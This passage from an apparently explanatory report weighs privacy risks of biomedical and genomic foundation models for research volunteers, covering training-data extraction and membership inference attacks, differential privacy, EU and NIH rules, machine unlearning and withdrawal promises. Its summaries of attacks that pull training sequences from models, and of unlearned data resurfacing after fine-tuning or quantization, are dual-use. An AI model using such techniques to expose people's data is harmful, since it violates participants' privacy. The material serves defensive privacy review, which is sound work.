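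Membership inference reveals less than extraction, because the attacker already has a person's record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker measures how well the model predicts the record, then compares the result with that of similar models trained without it. If this model does much better than the others, the attacker concludes that the record was used in training.

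The harm from revealing that someone's data trained a model depends on what their inclusion implies about them. An insurer would learn almost nothing from Lorraine's inclusion in a pool of 500,000 Americans, but if the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, her presence in the data would reveal a diagnosis.

Nobody can replace a leaked genome the way they can a password or bank details, and Lorraine's children share part of hers. But the attacker needs her genome to run the test, and anyone who has it can already learn far more about her from it than from the model.

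### What the experiments found

*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of extraction. The researchers prompted the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a public model that writes DNA, with short sequences from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. For each prompt they generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters, and they treated nearly identical continuations as a sign that the model might be reproducing training data. They saw only the model's output, as an ordinary user would.

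The attack produced 888 groups of similar continuations. Of these, 85 (9.57%) matched a training sequence over at least 500 letters, and 45 matched over at least 1,000. The longest matches covered the full 5,000 letters.

Related viruses share long stretches of DNA, so a model can produce a sequence that looks memorised when it has only learned from that sequence's relatives. Mao and colleagues therefore counted only recoveries that matched a single record in the data they searched and weren't repetitive, which left 22. They then dropped any recovery with a near-identical relative in the collection that had supplied the prompts. Eleven remained when "near-identical" meant 99% the same, and four, from two regions of DNA, when it meant 98%. Evo 2 does memorise some sequences, but much of what first looks like memorisation comes from the similarity between related viruses.

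None of this was human data. Two people's genomes differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, so a 5,000-letter stretch of Lorraine's would differ from another person's in about five places, and most of those variants would be common. According to Nemecek and colleagues, it takes a few hundred such positions to identify most people through genealogy databases. One recovered stretch would rarely identify her, but it could expose a rare disease variant.

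In a more controlled test, Nemecek and colleagues planted random 64-letter sequences, known as canaries, in the training data and repeated some more often than others. They trained four models, from 13 million to 7 billion parameters, on four sets of synthetic, microbial and other non-human or reference DNA. They checked whether each model predicted the canaries too well, whether it could complete them, and whether its outputs revealed which sequences had been in the training data. All four models showed measurable memorisation, but different designs failed different tests. A team that runs only one kind of attack can therefore approve a model whose memorisation another kind would detect.

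Some results are more reassuring. Duan and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, tested membership inference on language models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that it barely beat guessing when the training set was large. In earlier work, Nemecek and others attacked a clinical language model that had been further trained on health records and found limited but measurable leakage.

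*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) tested whether a public health-record model would fill in sensitive facts when given increasing amounts of a patient's history. The model leaked more when the attacker already knew more, and patients with unusual conditions were more exposed than others. An attacker who needs a dozen dated laboratory results to learn one more fact poses little threat, since anyone with those results has probably seen the record.

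Copying was worst with medical images. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on CT, MRI and X-ray collections. They detected copies of more than a third of the training images, and about two thirds of the generated images were copies of a patient's scan. These collections were small compared with those used to train foundation models.

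There is less evidence about single-cell models. Most public ones were trained on cell atlases that anyone can download, so an attack on them would reveal little that isn't already public. Single-cell data can still be sensitive. Walker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Private information leakage from single-cell count matrices*, matched donors' cell measurements to their genomes using known links between gene variants and gene activity. A model that generates realistic cells for one donor might allow the same matching, but few published studies seem to have tested this on foundation models.

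The results suggest that the size of the training set matters more than the type of data. A model trained on records from hundreds of thousands of people leaks little about most of them, while a model trained further on a small, specialised group is much more prone to leaks. Lorraine's heart model falls into the second group because its last stage of training used only 20,000 records. Training in sequence means her conditions don't apply to the general model, but it also makes the heart model the most likely to reveal information about her.

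Knolle and colleagues, cited by Mao and colleagues, found that an attack's overall score can hide large differences in risk between patients. For example, a model can be safe for 499,000 people but expose another 1,000 who have rare diseases.

### What an attacker learns from a membership test

If a test flags 1% of the people in the training data and 0.1% of the people outside it, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is in the data by 10. How confident the attacker can then be depends on how likely they thought membership was beforehand.

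Lorraine's study enrolled 10,000 people. If her state has 10 million residents, a randomly chosen resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the study. Testing every resident would flag 100 of the volunteers and 9,990 other people, so an attacker who assumed that a flagged person was a volunteer would be wrong about 99% of the time.

A former colleague of Lorraine's is better placed to tell whether she is in the training data. He remembers that she joined one of two heart studies at the hospital, and he knows that only one of them was used to train the model, so he starts with a probability of 50%. If the test flags her, that probability rises to about 91%.

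A membership test that detects only 1% of the people in the training data will probably reveal almost nothing about any one participant. But across a pool of 500,000, it would detect 5,000 people, and participants can't know whether they are among them. The average accuracy of an attack is therefore a poor measure of risk. A reviewer should ask how many members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags almost no one.

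### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. A training method has it if adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance called δ. A lower ε means stronger privacy. To achieve this, training software calculates how each record would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change, sums the capped changes, and adds random noise before updating the model.

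The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With δ at zero and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 means no test can identify more than about 0.27% of members (2.72 × 0.1%). An ε of 8, which researchers often use, gives a limit of 298% (2,981 × 0.1%), which is useless because it is above 100%. The table extends the calculation to Lorraine's two attackers.

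| ε | Most members a test can flag | Highest probability after a flag, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.73% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 98% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 75% | Over 99.9% |

Researchers can also use the formula to check a claimed ε. If a test flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, the model's true ε is at least 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), even if its builders claimed a lower value.

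These are worst cases, and known attacks usually do much less well than the formula allows. Ziller and colleagues (2024, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*) found that even a very large ε could stop attackers from reconstructing patients' scans, with negligible loss of performance. So a team that trains with an ε of 8 may get real protection, but it has to show this by testing, because the mathematics no longer guarantees it.

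A low ε reduces accuracy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and an ε of 2. It performed about as well as unprotected models from some five years earlier. In genomics, Nemecek and colleagues report that differential privacy protected models that predict traits against membership inference, but measurably reduced their usefulness. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) describes an attack that uses biological knowledge against language models trained on profiles of people's mutations. Differential privacy reduced the attack's success but did not eliminate it.

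The loss of accuracy is also uneven. Noise that hides any one person will blur a pattern that only a few hundred people share. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy dropped most for groups that were already under-represented. If re-consent has left a minority group with 320 records in the pool, strong differential privacy could erase much of what the model learned from them.

A reviewer who sees an ε in an application should ask what unit of data it covers. VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a team cuts each genome into 1,000 stretches and protects each stretch with an ε of 1, the guarantee for a whole person weakens to an ε of 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection. Relatives in the cohort also weaken the guarantee. If a participant's sister is included, removing the participant's genome still leaves about half of her variants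 in the data.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

A team that trains with a European hospital or pools a European cohort also has to determine whether the model's weights count as personal data. If they do, anyone who holds them has duties under data protection law, which does not apply to anonymous weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed when an AI model counts as anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024*, issued in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. A model trained on personal data is not anonymous simply because it contains numbers instead of records. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must decide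 case by case, considering every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The board listed the kinds of evidence a regulator may look for, including how the team chose and reduced its data, whether it used differential privacy, how well the model resisted known attacks, and what the team documented. A developer with no documentation will struggle to show that a model is anonymous, even if it is.

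The board did not analyse the special rules for sensitive data, such as health and genetic data, in the part of its opinion on lawful grounds for training. So the opinion helps a hospital decide whether a finished model is anonymous, but helps it much less in deciding whether it could lawfully train the model.

The test is harder to meet for published weights than for a model in a secure environment, because "anyone else" includes skilled attackers with unlimited time once the weights are public. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that coded data may be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify people. The ruling may help a team that shares weights with a few laboratories under contract, but it does little for a team that publishes them, since some downloaders may have the means to identify someone.

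### The dispute over the pause

Critics of NIH's pause object mainly that it prevents other scientists from checking results. If a team publishes a paper about a genomic model, only approved users can run the model, and nobody can once the project closes. In its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026), AMIA called for reproducible AI development and asked NIH to say whether secure enclaves would satisfy its policy. The pause also hurts small laboratories most. A well-funded laboratory can train its own model on the same cohorts, but a college that could have run the finished weights on one graphics processor cannot get them.

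The critics can also point out that NIH tolerates some risk elsewhere, such as when it publishes summary statistics. In its comments to NIH, the Association of American Medical Colleges asked the agency to apply the new controls to derivative data only where there was an identified security or privacy risk.

Defenders of restrictions reply that nobody can recall a released model. If an access committee gives a dataset to the wrong person, it can at least close the account and demand deletion. Once many people have downloaded a model's weights, the volunteers' privacy depends on future attacks being no better than today's. Leaked genomes also stay sensitive for generations. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which supports wide sharing, told NIH that trained models can leak data and that combined datasets can identify people even when no single dataset does. It asked for clear conditions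 on sharing models and for consent forms that mention model sharing.

The two sides disagree mostly about the burden of proof. The critics would restrict a model only if someone has shown a risk, while the defenders would release one only if someone has shown it is safe. For public release of models trained on individual genomes, the defenders seem right, because a mistake can't be corrected and the experiments on human cohorts have barely begun.

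But the argument doesn't support making approved users destroy their models. A model that stays in a secure environment reveals no more after the project closes than it did before, and destroying it removes evidence others need to check the paper. NIH could instead take custody of the weights at closeout and let other approved users apply for them, much as UK Biobank does.

### Sharing the use of a model without the weights

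NIH already allows an intermediate form of access for a different tool, the imputation server. Cheap genetic tests read only some positions in a person's DNA, and an imputation server fills in the rest by comparing those positions with a panel of whole genomes. The panel comes from controlled data, but users never see it. On the server that NIH's heart institute runs for its TOPMed programme, users upload their data and get back encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days.

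In its December draft, NIH asked whether to let approved users run such servers themselves. They would have to protect the panel against attack and meet NIH's security standards, and NIH or another federal agency would have to fund or operate the server. The American Society of Human Genetics wanted experts to try to break into each server before it handled controlled data.

A team could host a foundation model in the same way. The other laboratory would send questions and receive answers, while the weights stayed with the host. The host could log every query, block a user and switch the model off if somebody found a new attack, none of which is possible after a release.

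Hosting alone doesn't solve the problem, because Mao and colleagues extracted training sequences from Evo 2 using only its output. The host would also have to limit the number of queries and, for a model trained on human data, return risk scores or summaries instead of long stretches of generated DNA. NIH would have to agree, because the terms of the pause don't specify whether answering outsiders' queries counts as sharing the model.

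### A release test

Some of the evidence for a decision on release has to be collected before training, so the team should plan the test early. It could work through these steps:

1. **Check the terms.** List the rule on weights for every source in the pool and apply the strictest. If the pool includes controlled genomes from NIH, the answer for a public release is currently no, and the remaining steps only help decide who among the approved users may have the model.
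2. **Check the consents against the recipients.** A form that allows sharing with researchers may not cover a download page.
3. **Prepare the evidence.** Before training, plant canaries and set aside some people's records. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm in every 1,000 non-members, so the team needs about 10,000 held-out people to see even ten. A small cohort can't spare that many, and its team should say that it can't measure the risk this precisely.
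4. **Ask UK Biobank's three questions.** Find out whether the model can retrieve, generate or stand in for individual records.
5. **Attack the model.** Someone outside the team should try extraction and membership inference, and report the results separately for people with rare diseases, small groups and anyone who appears more than once.
6. **Compare the results with limits set in advance.** A detection rate of 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for a general population cohort, but not for the patients of an HIV clinic.
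7. **Choose the narrowest release that meets the need.** The options run from hosted access, through weights for approved users, to public weights.
8. **Record the decision and test again after any change.** If another laboratory trains the model further on a small cohort, the old results no longer apply.

Passing the test shows only that a model withstood the attacks known at the time, not that it is safe. This matters much more for public weights than for a hosted model, which the team can withdraw.

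The first step mostly settles whether the laboratory that asked for Lorraine's models can have them. It can have the general model if it becomes an approved user. It can have the heart model if it is also non-profit and studies heart disease, but the team should prefer to let the laboratory use that model inside the secure environment, because it was trained on the fewest people, which makes Lorraine easier to identify.

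If the team also wants to publish a model, it should first train a base model only on protein structures, non-human genomes and openly shared cell data. It could release those weights to everyone, then train a separate copy on the human cohorts and keep that copy under the cohorts' rules.

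## Honouring withdrawal after training

Suppose Lorraine reads about the model in her local newspaper and rings the hospital to withdraw. The hospital's obligations to her depend on what it promised, and the large research programmes promise less than many volunteers probably assume.

### What the programmes promise

UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal. At the lowest, it stops contacting the person but keeps using their data. The highest, "No Further Use", ends consent for future research and commits UK Biobank to deleting the person's data and samples, according to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026).

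UK Biobank also expects researchers to remove the person's records from data they already have, but until this year it relied on them to do so. On 1 April 2026, DNAnexus, the company that runs the research platform, began enforcing removal, as UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* explains. After at least two weeks' notice, a project loses access to shared files that contain the withdrawn person's data until its researchers accept an updated version. The system had run for three weeks when the data breach closed the platform. The instructions cover files but do not mention models already trained on them.

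People who leave All of Us can let researchers keep using their data or make the data unavailable for new studies. If they choose the second option, the programme removes the data "the next time we update the database", according to a fact sheet from the All of Us Research Program (2019). The programme's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that it destroys samples within three months of a request. It can't recover data from researchers who already have them, and it will release a person's old data again if somebody needs them to check a past study. Our Future Health, a British cohort, also can't remove people from research that has already started, according to its *How can I leave the programme?*

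NIH's genomic policy lets the hospital that deposited a genome ask for its removal when a volunteer withdraws, but NIH can't retrieve every copy it has distributed. Under the agreement users sign, NIH may update datasets to exclude information, and users must renew their access or close the project after a year. The agreement doesn't seem to require a team to delete the volunteer's genome from a copy it has already downloaded.

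Federal guidance, issued by HHS in 2010, is more permissive still. When someone withdraws from a study that HHS funds, the investigators must stop collecting information about them, but may keep and analyse what they already have, even if it is identifiable. They may also choose to destroy the data if the person asks, after consulting the funder. But any continued analysis must fall within the protocol that the ethics board approved. A 2008 protocol for a heart study might cover a new analysis of heart attacks in Lorraine's cohort, but it is unlikely to cover training a general biomedical model.

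In trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, data collected before a participant withdraws must stay in the trial's database, and the consent form may not offer to remove them (University of Utah IRB, *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*). The rule is meant to keep the trial's results valid. That doesn't require keeping the participant's data in an unrelated training set, so a modelling team can still exclude its own copy.

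In Europe, the effect of withdrawing consent depends on the legal ground for using the data, according to *Withdrawing consent to data processing under the GDPR*, a briefing from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health. If consent is the only ground, the organisation has to stop using the person's data once they withdraw. A university that relies on the public interest may be able to continue, even if it also asked for consent for ethical reasons. A team that pools a European cohort should find out which ground the cohort uses before making any promises about withdrawal.

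### Stopping use, deleting copies and removing influence

"We have withdrawn your data" could mean several things. The hospital can stop new use of Lorraine's genome within days by telling the repository not to release it again. Deleting the stored copies takes longer, because the team has converted her file, combined parts of it with other people's, and probably backed everything up. The team can find those copies using her code in the provenance record.

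Neither step changes a model that has already learned from her, and the influence that remains may be significant, as *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out.

Researchers who delete a dataset can easily feel they have also removed its influence from the models trained on it. In a debate on the UK Biobank breach, a member of the House of Lords described leading a study that used data from about 100,000 participants to develop AI algorithms for detecting an irregular heartbeat. When the paper came out in 2020, the team deleted all the data from its servers, as the contract required (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). That was good practice, but it would have left any trained algorithm unchanged.

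If the hospital tells Lorraine it has deleted her data when it has only stopped new uses of it, it has misled her, even if it has met every legal duty. It should tell her which of the three things it has done and when it expects to do the others.

### How many people withdraw

Few people leave large cohorts. UK Biobank recruited its 500,000 participants well over a decade ago, and about 2,000 of them (0.4%) have since withdrawn fully. Another 10,000 have asked for no further contact but let researchers keep using their data.

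The withdrawal rate rose after the April 2026 breach, though not by much so far. UK Biobank contacted about 425,000 people after the breach, and by 22 May, 276 had asked to withdraw. Of these, 158 had confirmed, nine had changed their minds and 109 were undecided. Most of the 158 chose No Further Use. The last letters had gone out only two weeks earlier, so the final number will be higher.

Earlier press reports about insurers' use of the data led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China led to 166. Judging by these figures, participants seem to care about who uses their data at least as much as whether it leaks. A team that announces a commercial partner can therefore expect some withdrawals soon afterwards.

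Low withdrawal rates don't show that everyone else is content, since some participants never open the letter and about 57,000 have died. But the rates are useful for planning. Those running a pool of 500,000 people should expect about a hundred full withdrawals in an ordinary year, and more than that within weeks of a scandal.

### Retraining without the person

Computer scientists took up the problem partly because of UK Biobank. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce an email the biobank sent to one of them, saying that some participants in the project no longer wanted researchers to use their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on UK Biobank data, and nobody had defined what deleting a person from a classifier would mean.

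Ginart and colleagues proposed that deletion is complete when the updated model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the person's data. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the records, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The weights therefore don't have to match, but the deletion method must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without that person's data would.

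Full retraining meets this definition automatically. The team removes her records and repeats the whole training run from random weights. Whether that is reasonable depends on the model. Foresight, the national NHS model, took only four days to train, so its builders could easily retrain it every year. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, took several months on more than 2,000 processors, and no one would repeat that for a single withdrawal.

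Some simple models don't always need retraining when a person withdraws. Suppose a model consists only of the average cholesterol of 10,000 people, which is 200, and Lorraine's is 300. Without her the average is 199.99. If the model stores averages rounded to whole numbers, it still holds 200, so once the team has checked this, they can simply delete her record. Ginart and colleagues used this idea in one of two new versions of k-means clustering, a method that sorts records into groups around central points. Across six datasets, their versions handled deletions more than 100 times faster on average than rerunning the standard method.

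If Lorraine withdraws her record after a neural network has been trained on it, the team can't subtract her contribution because nobody knows what the later training steps would have been without it. Each step starts from the weights that the previous steps left, so once her record has changed the weights slightly, every later step depends on that change.

### Training in shards

The best-known way to make retraining cheaper comes from Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. For a pool of 500,000 people and 20 shards, it would work like this:

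1. Divide the people at random into 20 shards of 25,000, with each person's records in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and never let the models exchange updates.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, ask all 20 models and combine their answers, by a majority vote or by averaging their predictions.
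5. When Lorraine withdraws, find her shard and slice, load the weights saved before that slice, and train that one model again from there without her.

The other 19 models were not trained on the patient's data, so they need no change. Retraining one shard takes a twentieth of the compute of a full run, and slicing cuts that by up to a third on average. This works because each model is trained separately on its own shard. Federated training also keeps each hospital's records separate, but it averages the weights after every round, so one patient's influence spreads to the whole model.

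The saving shrinks quickly as withdrawals accumulate. With S equal shards, one random withdrawal misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and k withdrawals all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

| Withdrawals handled together | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
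| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 158 | 20.0 | 100% |

The last row uses the number of people who had confirmed their withdrawal from UK Biobank by about four weeks after the breach became public. Even the hundred or so withdrawals in an ordinary year would affect nearly every shard.

A team could instead retrain a shard each time somebody leaves, but 50 retrainings at 5% of a full run each would take as much computation as two and a half full runs. Batching the withdrawals takes less, and it helps ordinary retraining just as much, since one full run without the 50 people handles them all. With batching, a team that shards its data therefore saves only 8% compared with one that doesn't. Biobanks already tell researchers about withdrawals in batches, as in the email to Ginart's group. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models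 through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests across several shards among SISA's main limitations.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only with fewer than about three requests per shard, or 60 requests across 20 shards. Slicing helped only when requests covered less than 0.003% of the dataset, or 15 people in a pool of 500,000. They thought this was enough because people had asked Google to remove about one item in a million. Full withdrawals from UK Biobank, at 0.4%, are about 4,000 times as frequent.

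Using more shards would again reduce the retraining needed. With 2,000 shards, 158 withdrawals would affect only about 152 of them, or 7.6%. But each shard would hold only 250 people, so for a disease that affects one person in 1,000, more than three quarters of the models would have no cases in their training data.

Accuracy already suffers with far fewer shards. Using 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on simple tasks, and retrained 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records after eight deletion requests. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster after 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the model's top five guesses. Learning thousands of diagnoses, like learning to recognise a thousand kinds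 of object, takes many examples of each.

Training a base model on public data first, and using shards only for the further training, recovered most of the lost accuracy. With ten shards, the remaining gap in top-five accuracy was less than one point. This approach suits a team that trains its base on protein structures, non-human genomes and open cell data. If the human cohorts enter only at the end, a withdrawal affects only that last stage. The sequence of general, health and heart models works like slicing, because the team can return to the saved health model and repeat the heart training without Lorraine's data. A withdrawal by any of the 400,000 people whose data trained the general model would still mean repeating all three stages.

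Bourtoule and colleagues also suggested placing the people most likely to withdraw together in small shards, which would reduce the computation needed for retraining. But a team would have to guess who is likely to leave, and the best predictors may be things like ethnicity and distrust of hospitals. A medical team shouldn't do this, because it would then be training its weakest models on the groups that research has served worst. Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might harm fairness.

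*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee holds if people's decisions to leave don't depend on the models already released. Lorraine, however, is leaving because she read about the model, and others may leave because of something it predicted about people like them. Drawing the shards independently of one another restores the guarantee, but a person's data can then be in several shards, all of which need retraining if they leave.

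Sharding a foundation model also multiplies the work after training, because another laboratory would have to adapt 20 models instead of one and run all of them for each question. Recent research still concentrates on much smaller systems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, tests versions of SISA on removing a whole category from a neural-network classifier, which is a different task from removing one person's data among half a million people's.

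### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the finished weights directly instead of repeating the training. In a common method, software adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the withdrawn records worse, while continuing ordinary training on some of the remaining records to protect the model's other abilities. This takes a small fraction of the computation of a full run, but unlike retraining, it does not guarantee that the withdrawn records no longer influence the model.

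Researchers test an unlearning method by comparing its output with a model retrained without the withdrawn records, usually on systems small enough to retrain. They compare the two models' accuracy on the withdrawn records, the remaining records and new data. They also run membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether the withdrawn records were in the training data. A good method should leave the model predicting a withdrawn participant's history about as well as a stranger's, rather than as badly as possible, because a model that had never seen her records would do the same. If the model does much worse on her than on strangers, an attacker can guess that someone removed her records.

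In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used a range of unlearning methods to remove chosen examples from image classifiers, which cut accuracy on those examples to about 50%. They then trained the models a little further on only the remaining data. Accuracy on the removed examples rose back to nearly 100%, although the models had not seen them again. A model retrained from scratch without the examples stayed at 50% after the same further training. The unlearned models had evidently kept information about the removed examples in a form that was easy to revive.

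This matters for shared models because other laboratories train foundation models further for their own use. A hospital in another state could revive what the model had learned from Lorraine by adapting it to its own patients, without knowing that her data had been used to train it.

Unlearned information can return without further training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested language models that were meant to have forgotten particular texts. With unlearning methods that also protected general abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That rose to 83% after the researchers stored the weights with less numerical precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of its effect.

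Leaving data out before training works much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as models given existing safeguards after training. A person's record is easier to keep out than a whole subject, so it should be at least as safe if it never enters the run. A team should therefore check for withdrawals immediately before training starts, when removing someone takes almost no work.

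There are fewer tests on medical models, and most involve images. Nasirigerdeh, Razmi and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning for Medical Imaging*, found that the methods they tried did well on both the withdrawn and the remaining scans but made the models worse on new patients, especially when many people withdrew. Hardan and colleagues (2025) tested a method called *Forget-MI* on a model that reads chest X-rays together with their written reports. It matched a retrained model on new patients and lowered a standard accuracy score on the withdrawn patients by 0.221 compared with other methods. A lower score on withdrawn patients is weak evidence of deletion, for the same reason as with Lorraine and the strangers. Deletion had also looked successful at this stage in the image classifiers that later recovered. No published test seems to have removed individual participants from a large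 genomic or health-record foundation model and then tried to recover what was removed.

Differential privacy can't fully honour withdrawal either. It limits each person's influence on the model from the start, but Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the limit has to be above zero for the model to learn anything.

Between full training runs, a team could use approximate unlearning to reduce the risk to someone who has withdrawn, but it shouldn't tell that person it has removed their data from the model.

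### When a regulator orders deletion

When regulators find that a company obtained data improperly, they have sometimes avoided the technical problem by ordering the company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has done this several times. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them.

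The closest case to a broken withdrawal promise is Everalbum, whose photo-storage app told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. It kept them, and it also used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. A 2021 FTC settlement required the company to delete the pictures and the models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar deletion in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

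These orders show that destroying a model is a practical remedy, but they offer Lorraine little direct help. The FTC acts against deception or unfairness in business, and a lawful model doesn't become deceptive because one volunteer leaves. The agency also has little authority over government bodies and most non-profit universities. It does have authority over companies that train on pooled research data, particularly if they have made public promises about withdrawal. European regulators have wider powers. According to the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models, they can order the erasure of a training set or the model itself.

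In American research, NIH has the equivalent power and has used it because a single participant had withdrawn. A hospital deposited data from someone who had already left its study, and 49 approved users downloaded the dataset before the hospital noticed. NIH had all 49 destroy their copies and "all resulting analyses", according to its *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). In another case, 64 users had to do the same because the data included 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing.

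Those users were analysing data rather than training foundation models. But since 2025, NIH has treated generative models trained on controlled genomes as data derivatives, so it would be hard to argue that a model isn't a resulting analysis. A team could lose months of computing because of a mistake at one hospital. Before a large run, the team should ask every source to confirm that its list of withdrawals is current. It should also save the weights before adding each cohort, so that it would have to repeat only part of the run after a mistake.

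### Whether one person's influence matters

The obvious objection to this effort is that Lorraine's effect on a model trained on 500,000 people is negligible. Removing her data would change the model less than repeating the training run on identical data does, and a membership test would probably fail to detect her. Retraining would use a great deal of electricity, and the money could instead fund research on heart disease, which is what she volunteered for. On this view, deleting her file and keeping the model gives her everything of practical value.

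The facts in this argument are right for most participants. They are less certain for people with rare diseases or in small cohorts, whom models are more likely to memorise. The team also can't tell beforehand which participants are affected without testing each one.

More importantly, if the hospital told a volunteer that it would stop using her data whenever she asked, that promise didn't depend on how much difference her data made. The argument that one person's data makes little difference would also excuse ignoring each of UK Biobank's 2,000 withdrawals, one at a time. NIH did not accept that argument when it made 49 users discard their work because of one person's data, although in that case the data should never have left the hospital.

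The strength of a volunteer's claim depends on what they were told. The asthma volunteers' form promised to destroy their blood when the study ended, so if their data had wrongly been used to train a model, they would have a strong claim to have it retrained or withdrawn. All of Us tells its volunteers that it can't recall data already in researchers' hands, so keeping a model trained before someone leaves breaks no promise to them. Lorraine's form says only that she may leave the study, and HHS would let her investigators keep the data they have. Her claim is weaker than the asthma volunteers', but stronger than that of someone who had read the All of Us terms, because nobody warned her that leaving might have so little effect.

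When a participant withdraws after training, the small influence of her data on the model is a good reason to delay removing it until the next scheduled retraining, but not to keep it in every later version.

### Promises a team can keep

A team that can't promise immediate removal can still promise dates. Suppose it retrains its model every year on 1 February and accepts withdrawals for that run until 2 January. The 30 days in between give the hospital time to tell the repository, and the repository time to tell the team. The old version stays in service until 1 May so researchers can finish their work and check the new one.

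If Lorraine withdraws on 2 January 2028, the February run excludes her, and the last model trained on her data retires four months after her call. If she rings a day later, she has to wait for the 2029 run, and the old model retires almost sixteen months after her call. That is the longest anyone would wait, so the consent form can say:

> You can leave at any time. We will stop giving your data to new projects within 30 days. If we have already trained an AI model on your data, we can't remove them from it. We will leave them out of the next version and stop using the old one within 16 months of your request.

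This is a much better answer than "it is impossible to remove you after training", which is all a team without a schedule can truthfully say. The annual cycle also fits NIH's rules, which already require approved users to renew their access every year.

The schedule has to cover everyone who holds a copy. The agreement for sharing weights should require each laboratory to replace the old version by the retirement date, repeat any further training on the new one, and confirm both in writing. UK Biobank struggled to get hundreds of institutions to confirm that they had deleted old data, which suggests that written confirmation won't be enough. Hosting the model makes the promise far easier to keep, because the host can switch off the old version. If the team publishes the weights, it can post a notice but can't make anyone act on it, and it should explain this on the consent form before volunteers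 agree.

Scientists will object that retiring a model prevents others from checking papers based on it. All of Us makes an exception for checking past studies, and a team could do the same by keeping one sealed copy of the model in the secure environment, open only to people repeating a published analysis. The consent form must mention this copy. The exception can't cover people whose data the investigators promised to delete completely.

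Annual retraining may be too expensive for the largest models. A team that cannot afford it could use the human data only in a small final training stage and repeat just that stage, or retrain every three years and say so. If it never intends to retrain, it should tell volunteers that withdrawing will have no effect on the model, and accept that some of them will refuse to join.

The form Lorraine signed included none of these terms, but the hospital can still apply them to her when she rings. It should tell her which models used her data, when the next version will leave her data out and when the current one will be switched off, then write to her when each change has happened.

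## Sharing the benefits

Suppose Lorraine decides to stay in the study and signs a new form that allows commercial use. A company adapts a model to the cohort's data and uses it to develop a profitable heart drug. Under American law, she almost certainly has no right to a share of the profits unless somebody promised her one.

### What donors own

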